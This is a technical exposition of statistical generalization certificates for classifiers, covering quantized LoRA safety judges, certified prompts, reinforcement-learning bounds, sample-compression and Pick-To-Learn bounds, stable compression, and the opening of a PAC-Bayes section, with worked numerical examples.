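Rounding the trained numbers more coarsely shortens the description, but it can also make the judge worse. Across 60 LoRA-GT adaptors, Lamb and colleagues found that rounding to four bits raised the training loss by 0.004 on average, and rounding to two bits raised it by 0.065. The two-bit increase was 0.125 before they optimised the scale. The natural scale is large enough to represent the largest number without cutting it off, but it rounds many small numbers to zero. A smaller scale preserves more of them but cuts off a few large ones.

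The number of examples determines whether a shorter description makes up for the extra errors. The following certificates assume a training error of 16% and use the formula of Lamb and colleagues with δ = 0.05. The longer adaptor has four 4-bit numbers per layer in a 32-layer model.

| Adaptor | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 34.8% | 16.8% |
| 528 bits | 63.7% | 17.9% |

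With 792 examples, the short adaptor would still have the better certificate if its training error rose from 16% to 42%, but with 300,567 examples, a rise of just over one percentage point would cancel its advantage. The experiments show the same pattern. On average, two-bit rounding gives tighter LoRA-GT certificates on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and four-bit rounding gives tighter ones on Aegis and BeaverTails.

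On a small dataset, a model with a short description can therefore get a lower certificate than a model with a longer one, even when it is clearly less accurate. For the smallest Llama Guard on Egida, an adaptor with one two-bit number per layer has a test error of 20.4% and a certificate of 39.4%. With four numbers per layer and four bits for each, the test error falls to 16.8%, but the certificate rises to 56.8%. The second certificate is higher because the adaptor comes from a much larger set of possible adaptors, so the 792 examples provide less evidence of its accuracy.

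### Prompts and reinforcement learning

A prompt is another short description of a classifier. If the language model is fixed in advance, the text of the prompt is enough to rebuild the classifier. Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this in 2023 to certify prompts for image classification, with thousands of labelled examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same approach with fewer than 300 examples.

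The researchers optimised a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, label online comments as hate speech or not. The shares of δ also come from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. These probabilities can serve as P(h). A text with a high probability under this model has a short description. To make suitable prompts more probable, they told the model in an introduction that the next text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech.

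With this introduction, the search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to describe. It was wrong on 13.1% of 160 training examples and 11.2% of the test examples, and its certificate was 46.8% with δ = 0.1. Without the introduction, the best prompt took about 64 bits and its certificate was 88.2%. A much longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a training error of 8.7% but a test error of 14.1%. It took 120 bits, and its certificate was above 100%. Madras and colleagues caution that the differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty, and they don't consider a certificate of 46.8% low enough to be useful.

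Part of the gap comes from the choice of formula. With the same 25 bits and 160 examples, the Occam's Razor bound is about 35%. That formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but the search algorithm tested promising prompts on more examples than poor ones, so the sample size depended on the results. If the examples for each prompt are a sequence of independent draws, ten more bits would cover a choice among 1,024 sample sizes and raise the bound to about 39%.

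This certificate bounds the probability that Gemini mislabels a new comment from the same source when it uses this particular prompt.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound a different quantity. In this kind of training, a model writes answers to problems and gets a reward for those that a program finds correct, for example by running tests on generated code. The researchers describe their bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for such training at the billion-parameter scale, with adaptors that change only a small part of the model.

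The model, Qwen3.5-4B, generates each word partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The bound is therefore a lower limit on its accuracy, averaged over new problems and over this randomness. Equivalently, it is an upper limit on the average failure rate, where a problem that the model solves in half of its attempts counts as half a failure.

The proof treats the random choices as part of the data. A standard method adds independent random noise to the score of each possible next word and selects the word with the highest total. With the right noise distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Once the noise is drawn, the answer depends only on the problem, the noise and the model, so the weighted union bound applies as before.

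Only the final model needs a short description, so the procedure first trains a teacher with a large LoRA adaptor by reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA adaptor then learns to imitate the teacher's word probabilities on answers that the student writes. The procedure rounds the student's 3,984 trained numbers to five levels and compresses them to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. The teacher's bits don't count, because the student can be rebuilt without the teacher.

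Zhu and colleagues test four subjects, with 438,908 to 2.5 million training problems each. The certified accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student retains 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the small adaptor by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gives bounds 15 points lower on average.

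The mathematics result shows where the gap comes from. With a 7,726-bit description of the student and 456,285 training problems, the formula gives a penalty of about 11 points at δ = 0.05. Nearly 8 of these come from the length of the description, and about 2 arise because the researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems instead of the full set. The remaining point accounts for randomness in the model's answers. This part could be almost zero, because the answers used for the measurement were generated after training, so the noise in them couldn't have influenced the choice of student.

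For database queries, the model was trained with a three-level reward that penalized malformed answers, but the bound is on plain accuracy. This is valid because the weighted union bound holds however the model was trained. A certified mean accuracy of 60% could come from a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every problem in 60% of attempts.

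## How can a few training examples certify a classifier that still makes mistakes?

Some classifiers can instead be described by a short list of training examples. Anyone with the training set, the training procedure and that list can rebuild the classifier, even if it has millions of weights. The examples not on the list then serve as a test, and the classifier may get some of them wrong.

### Rebuilding a classifier from examples

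The compression set is the subset of training examples from which someone can rebuild the trained classifier. Rebuilding some classifiers also requires a message, a short string of extra information. The reconstruction function, fixed before anyone sees the data, turns a compression set and any message into a classifier.

Bazinet and colleagues illustrate these terms with a decision stump, a classifier that compares a single feature of the input with a threshold. Suppose the company describes each text by 64 numbers, such as its length and its count of exclamation marks. A stump might flag every text that has more exclamation marks than training text 4,812. The compression set is text 4,812, which supplies the threshold. The message gives the index of the feature and the direction, here "flag above the threshold". There are 64 × 2 = 128 possible messages, so the message takes seven bits.

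The support vector machine needs no message. Its boundary depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors, and deleting any of the others would not move it. The support vectors are therefore the compression set, and the reconstruction function is the ordinary training procedure run on them alone. If the settings permit training errors, every misclassified training example is itself a support vector, so the compression set contains all the errors.

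A compression set can include almost every training example. In *A PAC-Bayes approach to the Set Covering Machine*, Laviolette, Marchand and Shah trained support vector machines on several small public datasets. The support vector machine kept 38 of 343 training examples as support vectors on a breast cancer dataset, but 169 of 170 on the bupa dataset. The set covering machine used five balls on bupa and made slightly fewer test errors, 62 against 66 out of 175.

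### The remaining examples as a test

Suppose the company chooses three positions in its training set, say 17, 230 and 4,812, before it collects any texts, and later trains a filter only on the texts at those positions. The other 9,997 texts had no influence on the filter, so they are as good as a fresh test set, and binomial tail inversion gives a valid certificate from the number of errors the filter makes on them. The filter's complement error is the share of these 9,997 texts that it gets wrong. The three chosen texts are excluded because a filter could memorise them.

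In practice, the training procedure chooses the positions after seeing the data. The weighted union bound covers this choice, as it did for descriptions in bits, if every combination of positions and message has a share of δ fixed in advance. The shares can be fixed in advance because the possible lists of positions are known before the data arrive, even though the classifiers depend on the data.

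Laviolette and Marchand (2007), in *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Stochastic Averages and Majority Votes of Sample-Compressed Classifiers*, point out that nothing distinguishes two sets of positions of the same size before the data are seen, so they give them equal shares. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n. A common choice for the share of one subset Sᵢ of size k, together with a message σ, is

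share(Sᵢ, σ) = ζ(k) · P(σ) / C(n, k), where ζ(k) = 6 / (π²(k + 1)²).

The factor ζ(k) divides δ among the possible sizes, giving smaller sizes larger shares. Its values add up to at most 1. P(σ) divides each size's share among the messages, and equals 1 if there is no message.

The theorem that Laviolette and colleagues proved in 2005 combines these shares with binomial tail inversion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all subsets and all messages at once. If the rebuilt classifier makes e errors on the n − k examples outside its compression set, its true risk is at most

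the largest p for which P(X ≤ e) ≥ δ · share(Sᵢ, σ),

where X is the number of errors in n − k independent trials with error probability p.

For the stump, n is 10,000 and k is 1. Suppose it gets 600 of the other 9,999 texts wrong, or 6%. There are 10,000 × 128 = 1.28 million possible stumps, and with δ = 0.05 the certificate is about 7.5%. If the company had fixed the stump in advance, the same test would have given a certificate of about 6.4%, so choosing the best of more than a million stumps raises the certificate by only about one percentage point.

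The certificate is much looser when the compression set is a large part of the data. The support vector machine with 38 support vectors among 343 examples makes no errors outside the compression set, but its certificate at δ = 0.05 is still 34%, while its test error was 4.4%. When the compression set contains 169 of 170 examples, only one example is left to test the classifier, and the certificate is practically 100%.

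### Why errors are allowed

Littlestone and Warmuth's original theorem uses the probability of a run without errors. The 2005 theorem uses the probability of e or fewer errors, for any e. For a fixed subset, the remaining examples are a fresh test however many errors the classifier makes on them, so the argument works as well for 25 errors as for none.

Their own way of allowing errors moves the misclassified examples into the compression set, which also lengthens the message. Laviolette and Marchand explain that part of the message must then indicate which of these examples are errors and which built the classifier. This is wasteful, because the classifier can be rebuilt without knowing which examples it got wrong. The 2005 theorem uses only the number of errors.

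The same waste occurs in a popular approximation to binomial tail inversion, which replaces the probability of e errors or fewer among m examples with the larger quantity C(m, e)(1 − p)^(m−e). This is a union bound over every choice of which e of the m examples are wrong. It is exact when e = 0 and becomes looser as e grows. It appears in the 2005 paper as a corollary, and Bazinet and colleagues use it as their "binomial bound" in place of the exact inversion, which they found very unstable to compute.

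One likely source of trouble is that some numbers are too small for standard double-precision arithmetic. In the largest experiment, the share of δ for a single subset is about 10^(−2,891), but double precision can't represent positive numbers much smaller than 10^(−308). Working with logarithms of probabilities avoids this problem.

### Losses between 0 and 1

The 2005 theorem covers only error counts. Bazinet and colleagues extended it to real-valued losses, such as the Brier loss, by borrowing a method of proof from PAC-Bayes. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound uses binary KL inversion. If r is the average loss on the examples outside the compression set, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average loss R satisfies

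kl(r, R) ≤ [ ln C(n, k) + ln(1/ζ(k)) + ln(1/P(σ)) + ln(2√(n − k)/δ) ] / (n − k)

for all subsets and messages at once. The first term is the price of choosing the subset, and in practice it is by far the largest.

The proof starts with one fixed subset. For any data distribution, the average of exp((n − k) · kl(r, R)) over possible datasets is at most 2√(n − k). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, so kl(r, R) is probably small. The weighted union bound then extends the result to every subset and message.

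As in the certificates for safety judges, the proof's extra term, here 2√(n − k), isn't necessary for a single model. Using the Chernoff bound for each subset instead would lower the certificate by only about 0.05 percentage points in the first example below.

Bazinet and colleagues also derive a version for unbounded losses, which they use for random forests that predict numbers instead of classes. This version requires an assumption about how rare large losses are. To compute the certificates, they estimated the possible range of the losses from the smallest and largest values in the training data, so the guarantee for these forests depends on an assumption that the sample can't confirm.

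### How Pick-To-Learn builds a compression set

Ordinary neural-network training uses every example, so it leaves no small compression set. Pick-To-Learn (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, 2023) creates one by controlling which examples the ordinary training method receives, while treating that method as a black box.

1. Start with an empty compression set and an initial model, which may be random or pre-trained on separate data.
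2. Compute the current model's loss on every training example outside the compression set, and find the example with the largest loss.
3. If this loss is below a fixed threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the example into the compression set, train the model on that set, and return to step 2.

For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The threshold is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If the largest loss on the remaining examples is below this threshold, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half on each of them, so it classifies them all correctly.

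The chosen examples are enough to rebuild the model. The first example picked from the full dataset had the largest loss of all, so it also has the largest loss within the compression set. If someone runs the same procedure on the compression set alone, this second run therefore picks the same example first and trains the same model. The same is true at every later step, so the second run also picks the examples in the same order. The order matters because many training methods give different results when it changes.

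This argument works only if the rest of the procedure is reproducible. The initial model, the random seed, the tie-breaking rule and the training settings must be fixed in advance or recorded in the message.

The argument also works for a model from the middle of a run. After 66 steps, the compression set contains 66 examples, and running the procedure on those 66 picks them in the same order and ends with the same model. Each checkpoint therefore has its own compression set. Since the theorem holds for all subsets at once, the company can compute a certificate for every checkpoint and keep whichever checkpoint it likes without further correction, because the factor ζ(k) already accounts for the choice of size.

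Paccagnan and colleagues certify runs that end without errors, using a bound made for that case. It is much tighter for those runs than the bound of Bazinet and colleagues, which also covers checkpoints that still make mistakes.

### Two certificates worked through

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on pairs of digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. One task was to tell 0 from 8, with 10,597 training images. They started from a randomly initialised convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, and added one image at a time to the compression set. They ran each experiment five times and reported averages.

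When the procedure ran until no errors remained, it chose 0.87% of the images on average, or about 92. The classifier labeled the other 10,505 images correctly. With δ = 0.01, the terms of the bound are as follows.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Choice of 92 images out of 10,597: ln C(10,597, 92) | 525.1 |
| Choice of the size: ln(1/ζ(92)) | 9.6 |
| Confidence: ln(1/δ) | 4.6 |
| Term from the proof: ln(2√10,505) | 5.3 |
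| Total | 544.6 |

Dividing 544.6 by 10,505 gives 0.0518. Since there are no errors, the inequality becomes −ln(1 − R) ≤ 0.0518, so the certificate is 1 − exp(−0.0518), or 5.05%. This agrees with the published average. Exact binomial tail inversion leaves out the term from the proof and gives 5.00%.

Almost all of this bound comes from accounting for the choice of images. If the network had been fixed in advance and had made no errors on 10,505 images, its certificate would be about 0.04%. In description-length terms, naming the 92 images takes about 758 bits, which is very little for a neural network. Bazinet and colleagues also tried a network with three layers of 600 units, which has more than a million weights, none of which enter the bound. It needed slightly more images, 1.21% of the total, and its certificate was 6.56%.

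The second case is a checkpoint that still makes mistakes. Bazinet and colleagues stopped each run where its certificate was lowest. For 0 and 8, the compression set then contained 0.62% of the images, or about 66, and the complement error was 0.24%, or about 25 errors among 10,531 images. The choice of images now contributes 398.0 instead of 525.1, and the total falls to 416.8. Dividing by 10,531 gives 0.0396, and the largest R for which kl(0.0024, R) is at most 0.0396 is 4.8%. The published average is 4.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points across the five runs. A small difference is expected because the calculation starts from averages instead of a single run's results.

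Stopping early appears to help under some formulas but not others. The next table compares three ways to certify the same two classifiers, all with δ = 0.01.

| Formula | 92 images, 0 errors | 66 images, 25 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tail inversion | 5.00% | 4.73% |
| Binary KL inversion (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.05% | 4.80% |
| Approximation that pays to identify the errors | 5.00% | 5.42% |

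The first two rows correctly imply that the company should stop at 66 images. The last row implies that it should continue until no errors remain, but the 5.42% comes from a loose step in the approximation, not from weaker evidence.

### Why accepting mistakes can tighten the certificate

With 66 chosen images and no errors, the certificate would be 3.9%. The 25 errors raise it by 0.9 percentage points, to 4.8%. Choosing 26 more images and removing the errors raises it by 1.2 points instead, to 5.05%, so the certificate is lower when the errors stay in the count.

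Each additional image adds a penalty of roughly ln((n − k)/(k + 1)), which is about 5 at this point, while each additional error adds about 3 in the same units. Another image is therefore worth adding only if it removes about 1.7 errors or more. Early in a run, one well-chosen image can correct hundreds of errors, so the certificate falls quickly. Later, each image may correct only itself and perhaps one other. In this example, the last 26 images removed 25 errors.

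Mislabelled examples are the extreme case, because a classifier can learn nothing from them that applies to other examples. Suppose the company's 10,000 texts again include a hundred pairs with opposite labels, and that a compression set of 100 texts is enough to classify everything correctly except one text in each pair. At δ = 0.05, the filter's certificate with these 100 errors is 8.6%. To reach zero errors, Pick-To-Learn must move at least one text from each pair into the compression set, bringing it to at least 200 texts. This raises the certificate to at least 9.6%, and the extra training on contradictory labels probably doesn't improve the filter.

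The digit experiments show the same effect on all five pairs. The certificates in this table use binary KL inversion.

| Digits | Chosen, run to zero errors | Test error | Certificate | Chosen, stopped early | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0.87% | 0.25% | 5.05% | 0.62% | 0.49% | 4.71% |
| 1 and 7 | 0.72% | 0.38% | 4.33% | 0.43% | 0.48% | 3.70% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.61% | 0.27% | 8.20% | 0.77% | 0.84% | 6.56% |
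| 4 and 9 | 2.23% | 0.77% | 10.52% | 1.26% | 1.13% | 8.60% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.15% | 0.47% | 6.29% | 0.65% | 0.70% | 5.42% |

The lower certificates come with higher test errors. For 2 and 3, stopping early cuts the certificate by 1.6 percentage points but raises the test error from 0.27% to 0.84%. A company that wants the most accurate filter therefore shouldn't choose a checkpoint by this certificate alone. It can choose one using separate validation data and then report that checkpoint's certificate.

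Even after early stopping, the certificates are about eight to ten times as high as the test errors. This is partly because Pick-To-Learn always adds the example with the largest loss, whether it is a useful borderline case or a labelling mistake, and does not choose examples to minimise the certificate. Bazinet and colleagues suggest testing other selection rules, such as ones that favour a diverse set of examples.

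On MNIST with all ten digits, Pick-To-Learn had a test error of 1.14% and PAC-Bayes training had 1.05%. Unlike Pick-To-Learn, PAC-Bayes training takes its own bound into account, and its certificate was lower, at 1.94% compared with 7.11%. However, the PAC-Bayes certificate applies to a randomised classifier, and computing it took 5,000 rounds of predictions on the data instead of one.

The theorem also covers other ways to choose the examples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) applies it to coresets, small subsets that other researchers had developed mainly to reduce the computation needed for training, and uses the networks trained on them as surrogates. A coreset drawn at random is a special case. Because it wasn't chosen for its results, the company's bound needs no penalty for the choice, and the remaining examples are an ordinary held-out test.

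### A language model with thousands of errors

In their largest experiment, Bazinet and colleagues train DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters (small by current standards), to decide whether Amazon product reviews are positive or negative. They used half of 360,000 reviews to train an initial model in the usual way, 36,000 for validation, and the remaining 144,000 for Pick-To-Learn. The initial model never saw these 144,000 reviews, so what it learned from the first half does not loosen the certificate.

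Pick-To-Learn then added 32 reviews at a time, and the researchers stopped it when the validation loss had not improved for 20 rounds. The final compression set contained about 1,138 reviews, or 0.79% of the 144,000. The model still got 4.73% of the remaining reviews wrong, nearly 6,800 errors, so a bound for the consistent case can't certify it.

Over five runs, the classifier's error on 400,000 test reviews averaged 5.60%, and its certificate with δ = 0.01 averaged 13.91%, with a standard deviation of 2.73 percentage points. Putting the average figures into the formula gives 14.1%. Choosing the reviews takes the equivalent of about 9,600 bits and accounts for more than 99% of the penalty. The approximation that includes the information needed to identify the errors gives a published average of 21.85%, because listing thousands of mistakes takes far more information than listing the compression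 set.

By the rule for adding examples, another review would now be worth adding only if it removed about four errors. The model already makes many errors, so one more error raises the certificate less than it would for the digit classifier.

The certified model's measured error was 5.60%, somewhat higher than the 4.19% test error of a model trained without Pick-To-Learn. The certificate of about 14% shows that the model is clearly better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time, but it doesn't show that the model's error is close to 5.60%.

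Bazinet and colleagues also certify the model's cross-entropy loss. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore treat any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001, which limits the loss to 11.51. They then divide the loss by 11.51 to put it between 0 and 1, as the bound requires. The average training loss of 0.12 becomes 0.0104. The bound on this scale is about 0.075, or roughly 0.87 after multiplying by 11.51. The published certificate is 0.86, and the test loss was 0.15.

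They describe both certificates as tight and non-vacuous, but this is doubtful for the cross-entropy. A model that gives every review a 50% chance of being positive has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, on any two-class dataset. A certificate of 0.86 doesn't show that DistilBERT's probabilities are better than that, so it is vacuous by the stricter test. This is partly because the rescaling allows for rare losses of up to 11.51, and a few of these could raise the average considerably without appearing in the sample. The error certificate doesn't have this problem because the loss on each example is at most 1.

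## Can the cost of choosing those examples be avoided?

Most of the penalty for choosing examples disappears if the procedure selects them in a stable way. The general bound includes a large penalty because it must hold for every possible selection rule. A rule that may pick any 92 images out of 10,597 could use its choice to encode about 758 bits of information about the labels of the others. Support vector machines and Pick-To-Learn don't have this freedom, so their certificates can use a smaller penalty.

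### What stability requires

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, call the condition preference. Let c(U) be the compression set that a procedure selects from a set of examples U. If a subset of U is not the one selected from U, it must not become the selected one when another example joins U. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule that is easier to check:

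c(V) = c(U) whenever c(U) ⊆ V ⊆ U.

If we delete any of the examples that the procedure left out and run it again, it must select the same examples as before. Most other papers call this property stable compression. Campi and Garatti call it preference and avoid the word "stable" because it could suggest that a small change in the data has only a small effect. A single new example may change the classifier completely even when preference holds.

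The support vector machine illustrates the condition. It keeps every text on the wrong side of its boundary or inside the margin around it, plus just enough of the texts on the edge of the margin to fix the boundary's position. Deleting any other text leaves the boundary where it was. But the list of selected texts must also stay the same, and sometimes several groups of edge texts would fix the same boundary. If the machine chose between them at random, deleting an unselected text and running it again could produce a different list. Campi and Garatti therefore choose between such groups using an ordering of all possible inputs that is fixed in advance.

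### Every error changes the selection

The proof replaces the true risk with the probability that one more example would change the compression set. It starts by adding to the compression set every remaining training example that the classifier gets wrong. Campi and Garatti show that this enlarged selection is still stable.

The true risk is at most the probability that adding a new text changes the selection, because every error on a new text changes it. Suppose the classifier errs on a new text, and we add that text to the enlarged set and run the selection again. If the selection stayed the same, so would the classifier, and it would still get the new text wrong. But the enlarged selection contains every text the classifier gets wrong, so it would have to include the new one, and then it would not be the same selection.

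A symmetry argument shows why this probability is small. Suppose the procedure selects k examples from the N training examples and the new one. All N + 1 examples come from the same distribution, so the new one is as likely as any other to be selected, with probability k/(N + 1). If it isn't selected, stability implies that the selection doesn't change. The average probability of a change is therefore at most the average of k/(N + 1). This argument doesn't require listing the possible subsets, so it avoids the term ln C(n, k), which made up almost all of the earlier certificates. The harder part of the proof is turning this bound on the average into a certificate for the observed k.

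### One count for choices and errors

The resulting certificate depends on the data only through k, the size of the compression set plus the number of training errors outside it, so an error inside the set isn't counted twice. In an example from Garatti and Campi, the compression set has 8 members and the classifier gets 3 other examples wrong, so k = 8 + 3 = 11.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most the value of p that solves

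(δ/N) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] · (1 − p)^(−(N−m)) = 1, summed over m = k, …, N − 1.

If k = N, the certificate is 100%. The sum has a simpler form. If X is the number of errors in N independent trials with error probability p, the equation is equivalent to

P(X = k) = (δ / Np) · P(X ≥ k + 1).

The last factor is usually close to 1. A held-out test with k errors uses P(X ≤ k) = δ instead, so the two calculations are closely related. For k = 11, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the stable certificate is 2.3%, compared with 1.8% for a held-out test with 11 errors.

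Campi and Garatti also give an explicit upper limit on their certificate:

k/N + (2√(k+1)/N)(√ln(k+1) + 4) + 2√((k+1) ln(1/δ))/N + ln(1/δ)/N.

For the same example, the four terms are 1.1%, 3.9%, 1.2% and 0.3%, which total 6.5%, nearly three times the exact solution. The sum is meant to show how the certificate depends on k, N and δ, and the authors advise against using it for practical computation.

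For a support vector machine, k is the size of the compression set, because the set contains all the training errors. For the machine with 38 support vectors among 343 examples, stability lowers the certificate from 34% to about 17%. For the machine that kept 169 of 170 examples, stability doesn't help, because k/N is above 99%.

### Pick-To-Learn with and without errors

Pick-To-Learn is stable for the same reason that its model can be rebuilt from the compression set. Its published bound uses a slightly looser, two-sided version of the 2023 equation, where k is the size of the compression set.

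Bazinet and colleagues computed this bound for the digit classifiers they trained until no errors remained. For the pair 0 and 8, they report an average of 1.04%, compared with 5.00% under the general bound. Across all five pairs of digits, the averages range from 0.86% to 2.53%, compared with 4.29% to 10.47% under the general bound.

The 1.04% appears to be too low. Solving the published equation for 92 of 10,597 images and δ = 0.01 gives about 1.25%. The 1.04% also can't be right because it is below the best held-out certificate, which is 1.10% for 92 errors in 10,597. A classifier fixed in advance is a special case of the theory, with an empty compression set and k equal to its number of errors, so a valid bound that never falls as k rises can't be lower than that certificate. The corrected 1.25% is still only a quarter of the general certificate.

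Bazinet and colleagues write that this bound can't be computed while errors remain. The restriction comes from the way the Pick-To-Learn theorem is stated. The algorithm stops only when no errors remain outside the compression set, so its theorem doesn't cover them. The 2023 theorem does, provided that the rule for stopping early is also stable.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps or according to separate validation data is stable if every example picked before the stop counts towards k. Stopping where the certificate is lowest, as Bazinet and colleagues did, is not stable, because that point depends on errors among the unselected images and deleting some of them could move it. The general bound does allow this kind of stopping.

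The union bound solves the problem here too. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is a stable rule, so a team can divide δ among the rules for each number of steps and then choose any of them. The table gives the certificates for digits 0 and 8 with δ = 0.01.

| Certificate | 92 images, 0 errors | 66 images, 25 errors |
|---|---|---|
| General bound, exact inversion | 5.00% | 4.73% |
| Stable bound, stopping step fixed in advance | 1.23% | 1.22% |
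| Stable bound, free choice among 100 steps | 1.36% | 1.35% |

Early stopping now makes almost no difference, because the two counts are 92 and 91. Under the general bound, adding an image was worthwhile only if it removed about 1.7 errors. Under the stable bound, images and errors count equally, so adding an image is worthwhile if it removes more than one error. A team that uses the stable bound therefore has less reason to accept a less accurate checkpoint to get a better certificate.

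The difference is larger for the review classifier, which had about 1,138 reviews in its compression set and nearly 6,800 errors. Its stopping rule used separate validation data. With k of about 7,900 out of 144,000, the stable certificate at δ = 0.01 would be about 5.7%, while the general one averaged 13.91%. If the published compression set leaves out the reviews picked during the final 20 rounds of waiting, the stable certificate rises to about 6.2%. The measured test error was 5.60%. These figures come from averages over five runs, and choosing the training settings by their results would require dividing δ further. Allowing for a hundred settings would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

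### How small the margin can become

Hanneke and Kontorovich used stability for classifiers with errors before Campi and Garatti did. Their *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) extended a proof that Bousquet and colleagues had devised for the consistent case. The proof divides the training examples into 2k blocks, where k is here the size of the compression set alone. The k selected examples lie in at most k blocks, so some half of the blocks contains all of them. By stability, training on that half alone would produce the same classifier, so the other half serves as a fresh test.

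There are fewer than 4ᵏ ways to choose half of the blocks, so the penalty for the choice is at most k ln 4, or about 1.4 per selected example. With 66 images, the penalty is 91 instead of 398. The resulting margin has order √(k/N), without the logarithmic factor of the general bound. Hanneke and Kontorovich had already proved that unstable schemes can't avoid that factor. But the improvement is mainly in the rate, because the proof tests the classifier on only half of the data and uses loose inequalities.

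The bound in the 2023 theorem depends on the number of chosen examples, k, mainly through k/N, and its margin above k/N shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N/N). In October 2026, Garatti and Campi removed the logarithm, giving a margin of order 1/√N for every k, the same rate as for a classifier fixed in advance.

The term k/N itself can't be removed. For example, with k = 200 and N = 10,000, one can construct a stable rule for random numbers between 0 and 1 that always rejects at least the lowest 2% of the range, so its risk is never below 2%. With probability at least one half, its count is exactly 200. Any bound based on k alone that gave less than 2% for this count would therefore be false at least half the time. The same construction works for every k.

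The 2026 result does come with usable constants. Besides the simple margin of six percentage points for 10,000 examples, the proof contains a sharper formula. For a whole number d chosen before seeing the data, and any k up to N − d, the certificate is

1 − [δ · C(N − d, k) / C(N, k)]^(1/d).

Garatti and Campi set d to about √N, which gives the right rate for every k. If the company can guess k in advance, another d may be much better. The next table is for the earlier filter, with 100 texts in its compression set and 100 errors among the others, assuming that a stable rule produced the filter. The values are N = 10,000, k = 200 and δ = 0.05.

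| Method | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Hanneke and Kontorovich | 25.9% |
| General sample-compression bound | 8.6% |
| Garatti and Campi, simple margin | 8.0% |
| Garatti and Campi, d = 100 | 4.9% |
| Campi and Garatti, explicit upper limit | 4.3% |
| Campi and Garatti, exact solution | 2.5% |
| Garatti and Campi, d = 1,500 | 2.4% |
| Held-out test with 200 errors | 2.25% |

The 2023 equation is the safer default because it needs no guess. With d = √N, the newer formula is slightly better when k is about half of N, but when k is 2% of N, it would be worse even with 10¹⁰⁰ examples.

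This filter made only 100 errors outside its compression set, but both of the best stable certificates are close to that of a held-out test with 200 errors. The remaining penalty for choosing the 100 texts in that set is that each counts as an error, even if the filter labels it correctly.

### What the observed count does not guarantee

The confidence level applies to the whole procedure, across all the counts it could produce, so it does not imply that 95% of the runs that end with k = 11 have a true risk below the certificate for 11.

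Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, proves that the size of the compression set alone can't support such a guarantee. For any size of at least one and any risk below 100%, he constructs a procedure that makes no training errors but exceeds that risk whenever it reports that size. The procedure almost always accepts every input and reports a size of zero, but on a rare kind of sample it reports the chosen size and accepts almost nothing.

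This procedure isn't stable, because deleting unselected examples can turn an ordinary sample into the rare kind. But stability alone doesn't remove the problem. A filter fixed in advance is stable, and if it guesses at random, it labels ten texts correctly once in 1,024 tests. When that happens, k is 0 although the true risk is 50%.

Calafiore also gives a less extreme example. A stable rule draws the smallest rectangle that starts at the bottom-left corner of a square and contains 20 random points. The rectangle depends on one point if the same point is both the highest and the furthest to the right, and on two points otherwise. The average risk is 9.3% in both cases. A formula that assumed in advance that the rectangle would depend on exactly one point would give 4.8%.

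This matters if the company trains many filters and publishes only the certificates with low counts, because the share of false certificates among those could be much higher than 5%. Using Calafiore's method to make a statement about a particular count requires knowing how often the procedure produces that count at different sample sizes, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

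## How does PAC-Bayes certify a randomised classifier?

Each certificate so far covers one classifier and includes a penalty for choosing it from many. But for a trained neural network, there are usually countless others with slightly different weights that perform almost as well. PAC-Bayes certifies a classifier that uses a network drawn at random from such a group, and the larger the group, the smaller the penalty.

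### Two distributions and the distance between them

The prior P is a distribution over models that the company fixes before it sees the certifying data. It plays the same role as the shares of δ in description-length certificates. The posterior Q is a distribution over models that the company chooses afterwards, in any way it likes. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to follow from P by Bayes' rule. If the prior is a bad guess, the certificate is looser but still valid.

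A randomised classifier draws a fresh model from Q for each prediction, so it may flag a text once and let the same text through later. Its true risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over models h drawn from Q, and its training error r(Q) is the average of r(h).

The penalty depends on how far the posterior has moved from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), for h drawn from Q.

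The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 filters. If the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,024, or 6.9, which equals the term the union bound adds for choosing among 1,024 filters. With a coded model in place of the filter, this gives the description-length certificate. If 512 of the filters are about equally good and the posterior spreads its weight evenly over them, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.7.

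### The bound and a worked example

The theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1 and any prior fixed in advance. For n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

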